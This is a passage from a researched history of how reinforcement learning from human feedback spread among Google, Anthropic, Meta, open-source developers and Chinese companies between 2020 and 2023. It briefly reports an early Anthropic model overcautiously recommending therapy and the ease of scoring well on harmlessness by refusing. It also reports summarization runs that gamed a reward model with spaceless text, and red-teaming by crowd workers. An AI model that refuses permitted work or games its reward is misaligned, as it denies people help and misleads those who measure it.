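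The results gave Google little reason to go further. Fine-tuning took the largest LaMDA model to 92.3% on sensibleness, a score that Thoppilan and colleagues thought would otherwise need a model larger by "multiple orders of magnitude". Its replies were more interesting than the crowd workers' own, though the researchers warned that the workers had no particular incentive to be interesting. LaMDA remained well behind people on safety and on backing claims with sources, the two scores that mattered most to a company worried about what a chatbot might say.

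### Google's first RLHF product

Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. According to Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, Bard first ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power and so could serve more people. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March (Hsiao and Collins 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*).

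The version of LaMDA in the 2022 paper had no reinforcement learning, but Google could have added some before launching Bard. Google Research (2023) wrote in a May post about the company's annual developer conference that Bard "leverages reinforcement learning from human feedback". Google therefore first used RLHF in a product no later than May 2023, and possibly a month or two earlier.

The same post covers PaLM 2, the language model that Google was then putting into more than 25 products. It attributes PaLM 2's progress to better use of computing, a better mix of training data and instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions. Gemini came out later, in December 2023.

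RLHF first appeared in a Google product about a year after DeepMind published its work on the method for language models. OpenAI had been selling a model trained this way since November 2022. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### Why Google didn't move sooner

There is strong evidence that ignorance was not the explanation. Besides DeepMind's staff, Google had employed Tom Brown, an author of the 2017 paper, soon after it came out. Natasha Jaques, whose work on the KL penalty OpenAI had built on, became a senior research scientist at Google Brain, according to the podcast TalkRL. Thoppilan and colleagues discuss WebGPT, which had both a reward model and a comparison with reinforcement learning. They may have added that citation at the last minute, since WebGPT was only a month old and LaMDA's design was already settled. But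 Google had ten more months before ChatGPT to change the design, and the InstructGPT paper came out early in that period.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before ChatGPT no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he set aside because it had many of the same people. That overlooks DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow. But he also asked for examples of RLHF teams that weren't "directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement, and DeepMind's doesn't qualify. The lab had co-written the 2017 paper with Christiano, and his former colleague Irving led the team. LaMDA's team better shows what Google did without such people, and it didn't use reinforcement learning. Most of Google's RLHF expertise was in a different lab from the one that built the chatbot.

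LaMDA's researchers may also have had no technical reason to use RLHF. By the end of March 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind had both published evidence that picking the best of many answers works about as well as reinforcement learning. Picking the best answer takes extra computing for every reply, which matters most with a large audience, and LaMDA had no large audience until Bard. Google was describing its chatbot as an RLHF product within months of having to run one at scale, which fits this explanation well. No statement from the LaMDA team confirms it.

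Caution about products is the most familiar explanation, but it explains only why Google kept its chatbots from the public. It is a poor explanation for avoiding RLHF, which had made Sparrow harder to provoke into breaking its rules and so should have appealed more to a cautious company. There is some evidence that Google was cautious. Thoppilan and colleagues stressed how far LaMDA fell short of people on safety, and Irving told Filan in July 2022 that a lot of work remained before such models were reliable enough for "actual settings". Google announced Bard with a promise that its answers would "meet a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness".

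Priorities differed too. Christiano, replying to Habryka, listed Google's decision not to scale up language models aggressively among the things that had shaped the field. That describes 2020 better than 2022, by which time Google and DeepMind had both trained models of more than 100 billion parameters. The goals of the people doing RLHF matter more. In their recruiting post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah and Irving (2022) described their recent safety papers as steps toward debate and similar methods. They worked on language models because these let people and machines communicate, and because they were examples of systems that might do harm. A team with those goals would publish Sparrow and move on to the next safety problem, and nobody at Google seems to have been responsible for turning it into a service until ChatGPT came out.

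The remaining explanation, proof of demand, fits the timing best. When Google decided to build Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA, LaMDA had been public knowledge for over a year, and DeepMind had published Sparrow and OpenAI had published InstructGPT. This research alone had not led Google to release a chatbot, but Google announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Google learned at the same time that people wanted a chatbot and that it could lose them to a competitor, so the two motives can't be separated.

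Google also had no record of users' requests like the one OpenAI had been building since January 2021. In an email seen by CNBC, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that "things will go wrong" but that users' feedback was "critical to improving the product and the underlying technology" (The National, *How to get access to Google's Bard AI chatbot*, 2023).

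## Anthropic before the release of Claude

At Anthropic, the people who knew RLHF best worked together with the people who built the chatbot, whereas at Google the two groups worked in different labs. Many of the Anthropic group had come from OpenAI. Dario Amodei and six other senior staff resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year, according to Perrigo's *TIME* profile, *Inside Anthropic*. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them.

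Amodei and Tom Brown, another founder, had co-written both the 2017 paper and the 2019 paper in which OpenAI first applied RLHF to GPT-2. Amodei had also co-written the 2020 summarization paper, and Amanda Askell had worked on InstructGPT before she left. All three already knew that RLHF worked and roughly how to do it, so Anthropic hardly counts as an independent adopter.

They had to leave OpenAI's code, labelers and customers behind. No one who was a lead author on OpenAI's papers about RLHF for language models appears on Anthropic's first two papers about human feedback. Anthropic's published list of who did what credits Yuntao Bai with most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse with the software for running reinforcement learning on large models, including PPO. Amodei and Brown, who had both seen the method work, led that engineering. The team had to build the method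 again and took its basic procedure from OpenAI's published 2020 paper.

### Testing the reward model first

Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., December 2021), investigated when learning from comparisons works better than imitating good examples. Askell, Bai and colleagues trained each of seven language models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two ways on the same pairs of better and worse answers. One version learned to write the better answer, and the other learned to give it a higher score, as a reward model does. The researchers then tested how often each version picked the better answer from a new pair.

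On tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarizing, the scoring models did much better than models trained by imitation, and their advantage often grew with model size. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as writing code that passes its tests, the two did about equally well. Askell and colleagues found this intuitive, because imitation learning must either discard all but the best of a set of ranked answers or copy mediocre ones. OpenAI's FeedME had the same weakness.

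The experiments tested how well models judge answers, not how well they write them. The researchers expected writing ability to follow from judging ability, because a language model trained against a reward model can't learn behavior that the reward model doesn't recognize as good. One of their stated motivations was to set expectations for reinforcement learning, which suggests they had not yet got far with it.

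One of the ranked tasks was a set of summary comparisons that OpenAI had released a year earlier. Anthropic was using it to decide which kind of training to invest in.

The paper also described a way to train a reward model with fewer human labels. The researchers first trained the model on millions of pairs drawn from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and versions of Wikipedia pages before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism. Large models then needed far fewer new human comparisons to do well. This suited Anthropic, which had no customers whose requests it could collect.

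Anthropic already had a chat interface that showed people two answers and let them pick the more helpful and honest one. Contractors had used it to make about 6,000 comparisons between models. In these comparisons, models improved steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters and hardly at all between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe that the two largest models were equally good. They attributed the result to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. OpenAI's team had also had problems with hurried labelers in 2019.

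### An assistant trained in weekly rounds

The full method followed in April 2022 with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic left out OpenAI's first stage, supervised training on thousands of answers written by people. Two Anthropic researchers had instead written 14 imaginary conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all. A base model continues in the same style when these are placed before a user's question.

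Anthropic trained the model to predict words as if the conversations were in its prompt, so that it wouldn't need them there every time. Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would have had a different effect. A base model given the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning it on that list teaches it only that such lists are common, so it won't start at 64. Anthropic's method keeps the effect of having the text in the prompt, and the resulting model was the starting point for RLHF.

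Crowd workers then chatted with the models about anything they liked and chose between two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations they picked the better answer. In the "red-teaming" conversations they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and picked the worse one. The models they talked to improved as the project went on:

| Who wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
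|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Each week the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and new RLHF models from scratch. A reward model learns little about excellent answers if it is trained only on average ones, and each week's new models gave better answers to compare. To check that the gain didn't come just from more data, the researchers trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second model.

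Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no customers to supply prompts for reinforcement learning, so it used 137,000 prompts from its crowd workers' conversations and generated 369,000 more by showing a large language model about ten good examples at a time. The generated prompts worked about as well for training as the crowd workers' prompts. But because they imitated crowd workers' requests, they can't be used to judge whether the model would have suited paying customers.

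Some of Anthropic's other choices differed from OpenAI's. It checked workers by reading samples of their writing, without testing whether they agreed with the researchers. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Anthropic used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, where OpenAI had stopped at 6 billion, and found that larger ones were harder to exploit. Its KL penalty was so small that it typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

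Anthropic's researchers also reported failures, such as early versions of the model recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A model can easily score well on harmlessness by refusing requests. The data also contained few examples of a good reply to a bad request, because workers had always picked the more harmful answer when red-teaming. As a partial fix, the researchers trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have workers pick the less harmful answer instead.

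### What the training did to benchmark scores

Anthropic reported that its larger models did not need the text-prediction training that OpenAI had mixed into RLHF to protect test scores. After RLHF, its models with 13 or 52 billion parameters scored higher on tests without worked examples and about the same on tests with them. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored lower.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model had lost some of its abilities. The two labs used different tests and training settings, and Anthropic had collected nearly all of its comparisons with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favored models of that size.

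A 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had already trained on Python scored modestly higher on a programming test after RLHF, even though the crowd workers had hardly asked about code. Putting a few examples before the original model's prompt raised its score slightly more.

These results gave competitors a good reason to try RLHF. Readers of the InstructGPT paper, published a month earlier, might have worried that RLHF would make their models perform somewhat worse. For large models, Bai and colleagues answered with an "almost-categorical no", and they saw little reason to release a model without such training.

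### How long Anthropic had been using the method

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", which Anthropic published in December 2021, says that its researchers "do not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models". This is evidence against the possibility that Anthropic, whose founders included inventors of RLHF, had been using the method privately for a year before publishing.

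The admission deserves some weight, since Anthropic's researchers had nothing obvious to gain from it and the details they reported are consistent with it. Reinforcement learning was sometimes unstable, and they had tried only what they called rudimentary variations of the settings. They dropped a 3-billion-parameter coding model from one experiment because they couldn't get it to train stably. The admission also doesn't contradict Amodei's and Brown's history, because OpenAI's 2019 model had 774 million parameters and Anthropic's largest was 67 times that size.

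Anthropic updated its models weekly for five weeks before its April 2022 paper, so crowd workers were talking to RLHF models by early March at the latest. There were earlier versions too, including the ones that kept recommending therapy. The December 2021 paper still describes reinforcement learning as something to prepare for, though its experiments must have been some weeks old by then. Anthropic therefore probably had its first working RLHF model between late 2021 and February 2022, and published two to six months later. That gap is shorter than the likely gaps for OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite.

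Anthropic's staff were using its RLHF models by the time it published the method. The paper includes a conversation in which a researcher asks a model for help with a software container that won't shut down properly. But most of the company's private use of RLHF models came in the eleven months between publishing the method and first selling a model trained with it.

### Sharing the data

Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the red-teaming comparisons later. This let outsiders train a reward model for a general assistant without hiring labelers.

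Bai and colleagues also argued that other labs should do the same. As AI systems become more powerful, mistakes in aligning them become more harmful. Catching those mistakes takes a community of experts who can test each other's results, which can't form if companies keep what they know to themselves. If alignment data becomes a "commercial moat", an advantage that keeps competitors out, the whole industry may end up less safe. So companies should keep such data separate from their commercial data and share it. Bai and colleagues also suggested that an independent body with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could create a high-quality data set, so that companies with a financial interest wouldn't be the only ones deciding how AI should behave.

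Anthropic's researchers complained that some recent work had been published without its data, and that a company could cite its customers' privacy as a reason to withhold data. They named nobody, but InstructGPT fits the description, because its data came largely from customers and OpenAI had not released it.

The argument's weak point is its claim that sharing alignment data is harmless. The researchers accepted that language models could do harm, but thought that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". In the same paper, they reported that the training improves the abilities of large models and makes them easier to sell. Such data helps a competitor build a better product sooner, which is harmful if you think AI is advancing too fast. The researchers did discuss other dangers, such as censorship, fraud and someone reversing the reward to produce a harmful model. Askell and colleagues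 had been more open about this four months earlier, when they wrote that their comparisons of training methods might help to improve AI capabilities "without regard for safety".

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains how the company reconciled publishing its RLHF work with its concern about speeding up AI progress. Anthropic generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable across the board, but it puts RLHF in a separate category called "alignment capabilities", while acknowledging that such techniques are often economically valuable. It defends RLHF as real safety research because later safety methods depended on it, and because developers may invest more in safety if doing so also makes their models more useful. Both points may be right, but they don't change what a competitor could do with the paper and the data. Judging by the benchmark scores in Anthropic's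 own paper, RLHF could also be classed as research that makes AI more capable across the board.

### The chatbot that stayed inside

Anthropic published its RLHF method in April 2022 but did not release the resulting chatbot until March 2023. The earliest account is in the same document, which Anthropic posted on 8 March 2023, shortly before the launch. It dates the first version of Claude to spring 2022. The company decided to use Claude for safety research rather than release it, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

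Perrigo puts the decision in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees and had "just finished training" a chatbot that impressed everyone who worked on it. ChatGPT came out about three months later, so the decision would have been around the end of August. The two dates are compatible if Anthropic trained a first version in the spring and kept improving it. Either way, Anthropic could have released a chatbot at least three months before ChatGPT.

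In February 2026, Amodei explained the decision to delay a release on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. NDTV quotes him as saying that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said that once OpenAI released ChatGPT, the race had started anyway and Anthropic could go ahead. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay, but that Anthropic lost its chance to lead the consumer market.

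The 2023 document supports most of this. It confirms that Claude existed and that Anthropic held it back, and it mentions the decision right after saying that the company didn't want to speed up AI progress. It doesn't say that Anthropic feared starting a race by releasing Claude. That reason appears in Perrigo's 2024 profile, where Amodei said he suspected the decision had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

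All of these accounts come from Anthropic, and the story has become useful to the company. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026), published in November shortly before the company's shares began trading, opens with the unreleased Claude and reports that the founders told investors they were ready to make the same decision again. Fear of a race may not have been the only reason for holding Claude back in 2022. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to run a free public chatbot, though nobody at Anthropic has given that as a reason.

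Claude was no longer a plain RLHF model when Anthropic released it, and Anthropic had not sold a model trained with plain RLHF before then. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* describes a closed beta of two versions, which Anthropic had trained with Constitutional AI. In this technique, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, which reduces the need for human feedback.

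### Whether word of Claude hurried ChatGPT

OpenAI may have known about Claude while Anthropic was still holding it back from the public. In an online discussion about whether Anthropic deserved credit for its restraint, one commenter's best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT "in substantial parts" because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The commenter gave this only about a 30% chance, since there were many other possible explanations.

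Journalists have since found support for part of it. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail reprinted in June, cites four people familiar with the events, who said that rumors of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022 and that Sam Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of them remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI had previously considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

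*How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, an early 2023 *New York Times* column carried by *Khaleej Times*, gives nearly the same account but doesn't name the rivals. It describes the same order in mid-November and a release 13 days later. Its sources, three people with knowledge of the company, said some executives feared that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. The executives also hoped that an early release would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4. The rivals they had in mind could also have been Google or Meta.

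The hurry is well established, and rivalry was one reason for it. The claim that the rival was Anthropic depends on the recollections of four anonymous sources, which Reuters published three and a half years later, when the two companies were openly hostile and racing to go public. Some of the four may also have spoken to the *Times* in 2023. Still, their specific account of the timing matches the earlier one, and the link to Anthropic now looks considerably more likely than 30%.

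The commenter's claim that OpenAI *developed* ChatGPT because of Claude is probably wrong. John Schulman's team had already spent most of 2022 on its chat assistant, and Reuters' sources say another group was building a "super-assistant" at the same time. OpenAI had also used RLHF on language models before Anthropic existed, so it didn't learn the method from a rumor about Claude. The rumor can only have affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

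That complicates Amodei's estimate of a few months gained. If Anthropic had released Claude at the end of August 2022 and the public had reacted as it did to ChatGPT, the race would have started three months earlier than it did. If Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release a chatbot, and the race would have started three and a half months later than it did. Anthropic may therefore have delayed the race by keeping Claude private and hastened it by about as much by building Claude and letting word get out.

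The March date was only a plan, however. *Forbes* reported in February 2023, as Willison recalls, that OpenAI nearly didn't release the chatbot at all. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told the magazine that none of the staff had been "that enamored by it". Without a rival to worry about, OpenAI might have held it back past March.

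## Meta, open-source developers and Chinese companies after the papers

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all employed people who had co-written the 2017 paper. As far as their publications show, Meta, the Chinese AI companies, and the volunteers and startups building open-source AI software did not have any of these people. If anyone learned a new method from the papers, it was probably these groups.

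Meta, open-source developers and Chinese companies were slow to use RLHF. In May 2023, three years and eight months after OpenAI published work applying RLHF to a language model, few companies beyond OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used the method, although many others were working on it.

### Meta's chatbot without reinforcement learning

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot online for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built it on OPT-175B, its own base model, which was the same size as GPT-3. The paper cites the InstructGPT paper, then five months old, as evidence that further training brings large gains. Meta also mixed ordinary text prediction into its training, for much the same reason as OpenAI, but it did not use the reinforcement learning method in the InstructGPT paper.

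The team had compared several ways of learning from human feedback, none of which used reinforcement learning. Crowd workers talked to smaller chatbots that could search the web. They marked replies as good or bad, described what was wrong, or corrected the step that had failed, for instance by writing a better search query. Before training on this feedback, one of the chatbots gave good replies 49.3% of the time. Using a model trained on the good and bad marks to choose among its replies raised that to 53.7%, and training on the corrected steps raised it to 56.7%. The best result, 59.1%, came from combining the corrections with the marks, using Meta's own technique for steering the chatbot away from disliked replies word by word.

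The version Meta released used only the corrections, so it was closer to supervised fine-tuning than to RLHF. People rated 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B given a few examples in its prompt.

Shuster and colleagues thought that paying crowd workers for data "does not ultimately scale in size" and that the data might not reflect what real users want. They hoped to learn from the public instead, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The MIT group had made similar objections to paid judgements in 2019.

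Another group at Meta questioned whether human judgements were necessary. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to imitate 1,000 example answers. They picked 750 from online forums and how-to articles and wrote most of the rest themselves. They hypothesised that a model learns nearly everything it knows from predicting text, and that further training mostly teaches it a style of answering.

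Crowd workers compared LIMA with commercial models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, 58% against Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the people who did so had been in contact with those who wrote the training prompts. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

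LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs little further training to give decent answers, but weak evidence that a company could sell a chatbot trained this way. Meta didn't try to sell one, and two months later it released a chatbot trained on more than a million human comparisons. Two of the LIMA researchers, Puxin Xu and Yuning Mao, also worked on that chatbot.

### What Meta took from the papers for Llama 2

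Meta's *Model Details* for Llama 2 dates the training to between January and July 2023, so training began within about two months of ChatGPT's release. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) are unusually specific about where each part came from. They credit the idea of RLHF to the 2017 paper, and they took the reward model's loss from InstructGPT and the reinforcement learning setup from OpenAI's summarization work. To keep the chatbot following its instructions over a long conversation, they drew on Anthropic's method of training a model to act as if a text were in its prompt.

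While Meta's labelers were still getting started, the company trained its first reward models on comparisons that others had released, including about 166,000 from Anthropic and 190,000 from OpenAI. It kept this data in the mixture afterwards because it seemed to do no harm. Anthropic had argued for sharing alignment data so that other labs could build on it, as Meta did.

Meta's team also had expertise of its own. Thomas Scialom, one of the two corresponding authors, had published related work on training text generators in 2020, and the team cites it for one of its steps. But many of the team had preferred human-written examples at first, and reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. They changed their minds partly after checking 180 examples by hand and finding that the model's answers were often as good as those people had written. The team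 stopped at 27,540 written examples and shifted its effort to collecting comparisons of the model's answers.

Meta's labelers made 1,418,091 comparisons, about four times as many as the Anthropic and OpenAI sets contained together. A labeler wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and said how much better the chosen one was on a four-step scale. Touvron and colleagues put that extra information into the loss as a margin $m$, which is larger when the labeler saw a bigger difference:

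$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss when both answers score equally, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well above 1.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, it used only the safety score if the prompt was risky or that score fell below 0.15, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. High scores elsewhere therefore couldn't offset a clear safety violation, as they could in DeepMind's Sparrow.

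New comparisons arrived every week, and Meta's team trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, training the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers, and after that it added PPO. The team calls both methods reinforcement learning, but under the stricter definition, which excludes rejection sampling, Meta was doing RLHF only toward the end of the project.

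The gains built up over the rounds, though their size depends on who is judging:

| Judge | Result against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | Ahead on both helpfulness and safety after the third version |
| GPT-4 | The final version won more than 60% of the time |
| People, on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts | The final version won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5% |

The human evaluations deserve the most weight, and they show a draw. Even that overstates Llama 2's relative performance, because the prompts included no programming or reasoning. On a standard programming test, the largest Llama 2 base model scored 29.9, compared with 48.1 for GPT-3.5.

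The third version was worse at writing rhyming poems because it had learned only from the second version's answers. The team fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. Generating text during PPO was also about 20 times slower than it should have been until the team changed how it spread the model across machines. After that, one round of PPO on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, and a full run of 200 to 400 rounds took between 18 and 37 hours.

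The comparisons took far more human effort. Nathan Lambert estimated their price in *Llama 2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, and later corrected the estimate by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. Meta found that its reward models were still improving as the data grew, so a richer competitor could have trained better ones by buying more labels.

### From OpenAI's 2019 code to free software

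Open-source developers started from the code OpenAI released with its 2019 paper, which could train only a 124-million-parameter model. In 2020 Leandro von Werra created TRL, a free library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Its PPO code "largely follows the structure" of the 2019 paper, according to the *TRL* documentation (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020). One example has a model continue reviews, a small task much like OpenAI's task of writing cheerful stories. An outsider had therefore copied the published method within 15 months, but only at a size with little commercial use.

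TRL inspired trlX, whose makers thank von Werra for it in *trlX* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2023). CarperAI, a research group within the open-source collective EleutherAI, released trlX in October 2022 and called it the first public RLHF software able to train models with billions of parameters. A week later, CarperAI announced a coalition to train and release instruction-following models. According to TechTarget, the members included Scale AI, which had supplied labelers to OpenAI, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to the project's current documentation, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, trlX supports models of up to 20 billion parameters on its standard setup and larger ones with Nvidia's software.

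CarperAI did this more than a month before ChatGPT came out, so the InstructGPT paper and the models OpenAI was selling were enough to convince some people that RLHF was worth the effort, though not Google or Meta. Outsiders could also easily misread OpenAI's product line. CarperAI's announcement credits OpenAI with pioneering the technique in its InstructGPT model "last year", meaning 2021, when OpenAI wasn't yet selling any model known to be trained with reinforcement learning.

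In January 2023, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* explained how to repeat OpenAI's 2020 summarization work with trlX. Later that year, in *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) trained models on two well-known tasks with public preference data. People or stand-in judges preferred the results about as often as in the original papers.

### Details the papers left out

The finding that mattered most to companies, that the benefits of RLHF grow with model size, took longer to reproduce. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues did so in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* in March 2024, three and a half years after OpenAI published the original. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the comparisons OpenAI had released. The two larger sizes beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from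 the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, whereas OpenAI had used human judges.

The paper alone was not enough, so the team also worked from the released code and the behavior of OpenAI's trained model. Reading the code, they found that the paper's formula for setting the reward model's starting weights was missing a square root. The paper specified a million training episodes, but the data set had only 116,722 posts, so they guessed that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused the posts.

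A harder puzzle was how OpenAI had scored unfinished summaries. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the marker that ends a text, so a summary that never reaches the marker gets a score that is close to meaningless. The model OpenAI released always finished within 48 tokens, so Huang and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had given every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, as the 2019 paper had described. This makes the scores valid and teaches the model to be brief.

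They also warn against the common shortcut of using the end marker to fill the blank space after short texts. Training normally skips the filler, so it skips the real end marker too, and the model never learns to stop writing.

Even with the details in place, two of their runs with the smallest model failed. The reward model gave high scores to summaries with the spaces between words removed, and the model learned to write strings beginning "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". These runs scored higher than the others on the formula that PPO maximizes, but the judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

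These details are easy to understand, and an engineer could use any of them within minutes of hearing about it. But getting any one wrong can make a run fail without any sign of the cause, and a lab that already had the method working had found them all. Irving could take this sort of knowledge to DeepMind, and Amodei and Brown could take it to Anthropic.

### China

Baidu, China's largest search company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and listed RLHF among the techniques behind it. Two days earlier, the Beijing startup Zhipu AI had released ChatGLM-6B, a small open model whose description also mentions RLHF. Each company was therefore using something it called RLHF by those dates. The statements don't show how many comparisons either company had collected or whether reinforcement learning contributed much to the models' behavior, and companies had used the term loosely before.

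If the statements are accurate, both companies had RLHF working within about a year of the InstructGPT paper and three and a half months of ChatGPT's release. That is quick for a company starting from nothing, which would have had to recruit labelers, collect comparisons, train a reward model and get PPO stable. They may have begun before ChatGPT came out, or done a modest amount of RLHF on top of supervised training.

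Better evidence of what was difficult comes from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who worked with staff of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (July 2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues called stable RLHF training "a puzzle" and wrote that the cost of trial and error was so high that researchers hardly dared to start on it.

One problem Zheng and colleagues describe is that PPO needs four models to work together: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value model, which predicts how well an unfinished output will score. This becomes harder as the models grow. Another problem is that the usual signs of progress mislead. A rising reward can mean that the model is improving or that it is exploiting the reward model, as OpenAI's summarization team had shown. Zheng and colleagues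 recommend watching the length of the outputs, how predictable the text is, and how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

They found that limiting this drift was the most important factor, and combined the settings that worked into a version of PPO they called PPO-max. They tested it on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and released the code, along with reward models in Chinese and English. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise calls RLHF "practically challenging" to implement successfully. By mid-2023 the formulas had been public for almost four years, but university researchers still regarded the training as an unsolved problem.

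### What a newcomer could read and what it had to buy

The formulas and the data format were the easiest parts to copy. Meta, the Fudan group and Huang's team all used the pairwise loss and KL penalty that OpenAI had published, with minor additions.

Researchers learned how to keep training stable mostly by running experiments that failed. This became easier in 2023 and 2024, when Meta and the Fudan and Hugging Face researchers published what had worked for them. By then OpenAI was publishing much less, and when Llama 2 came out, Lambert wrote that research sharing was "at an all-time low".

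Developers had to pay for human judgements unless the data Anthropic and OpenAI had released was enough. Many open-source developers saved money by skipping RLHF and training a model to imitate the outputs of one that had been through it. Alpaca and Vicuna, two popular chatbots from early 2023, were trained on answers from OpenAI's models. This passed on some of the effects of OpenAI's labeling but not the method. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) reviewed the first wave of open alternatives and found that few projects shared the data from this stage of training.

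A strong base model was the most expensive item, and most of these developers couldn't have made one. Meta's release of the LLaMA models in February 2023 gave them one to build on. The Fudan researchers credit open models like LLaMA with bringing the field quickly to supervised fine-tuning, the step before RLHF.

The dates below are the latest by which each developer had a working version:

| Developer | Working version | Months after OpenAI's 2019 paper | Months after the InstructGPT paper | Timing relative to ChatGPT |
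|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, for small models | 2020 | 4 to 15 | Came before it | Before |
| CarperAI's trlX | October 2022 | 37 | 7 | More than a month before |
| Zhipu and Baidu | March 2023 | 42 | 12 | Three and a half months after |
| Meta's Llama 2 | January to July 2023 | 40 to 46 | 10 to 16 | One to eight months after |
| Fudan's PPO-max | July 2023 | 46 | 16 | Seven months after |

Meta is the clearest case of a company that, judging by the timing, seems to have adopted the published method because of ChatGPT. Its researchers knew of the InstructGPT method in August 2022 and didn't use it. After ChatGPT came out, another team at Meta followed the method closely. The trlX developers didn't need ChatGPT as a reason to use the method. For Baidu and Zhipu, the dates are consistent with either the papers or ChatGPT being the reason.

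### Direct preference optimization and what came after

In May 2023, just before Llama 2 came out, researchers at Stanford published a way to learn from comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the ideal model that RLHF aims at, which gives each output a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

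$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The extra term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss leaves a formula that contains only the model in training and its starting copy:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

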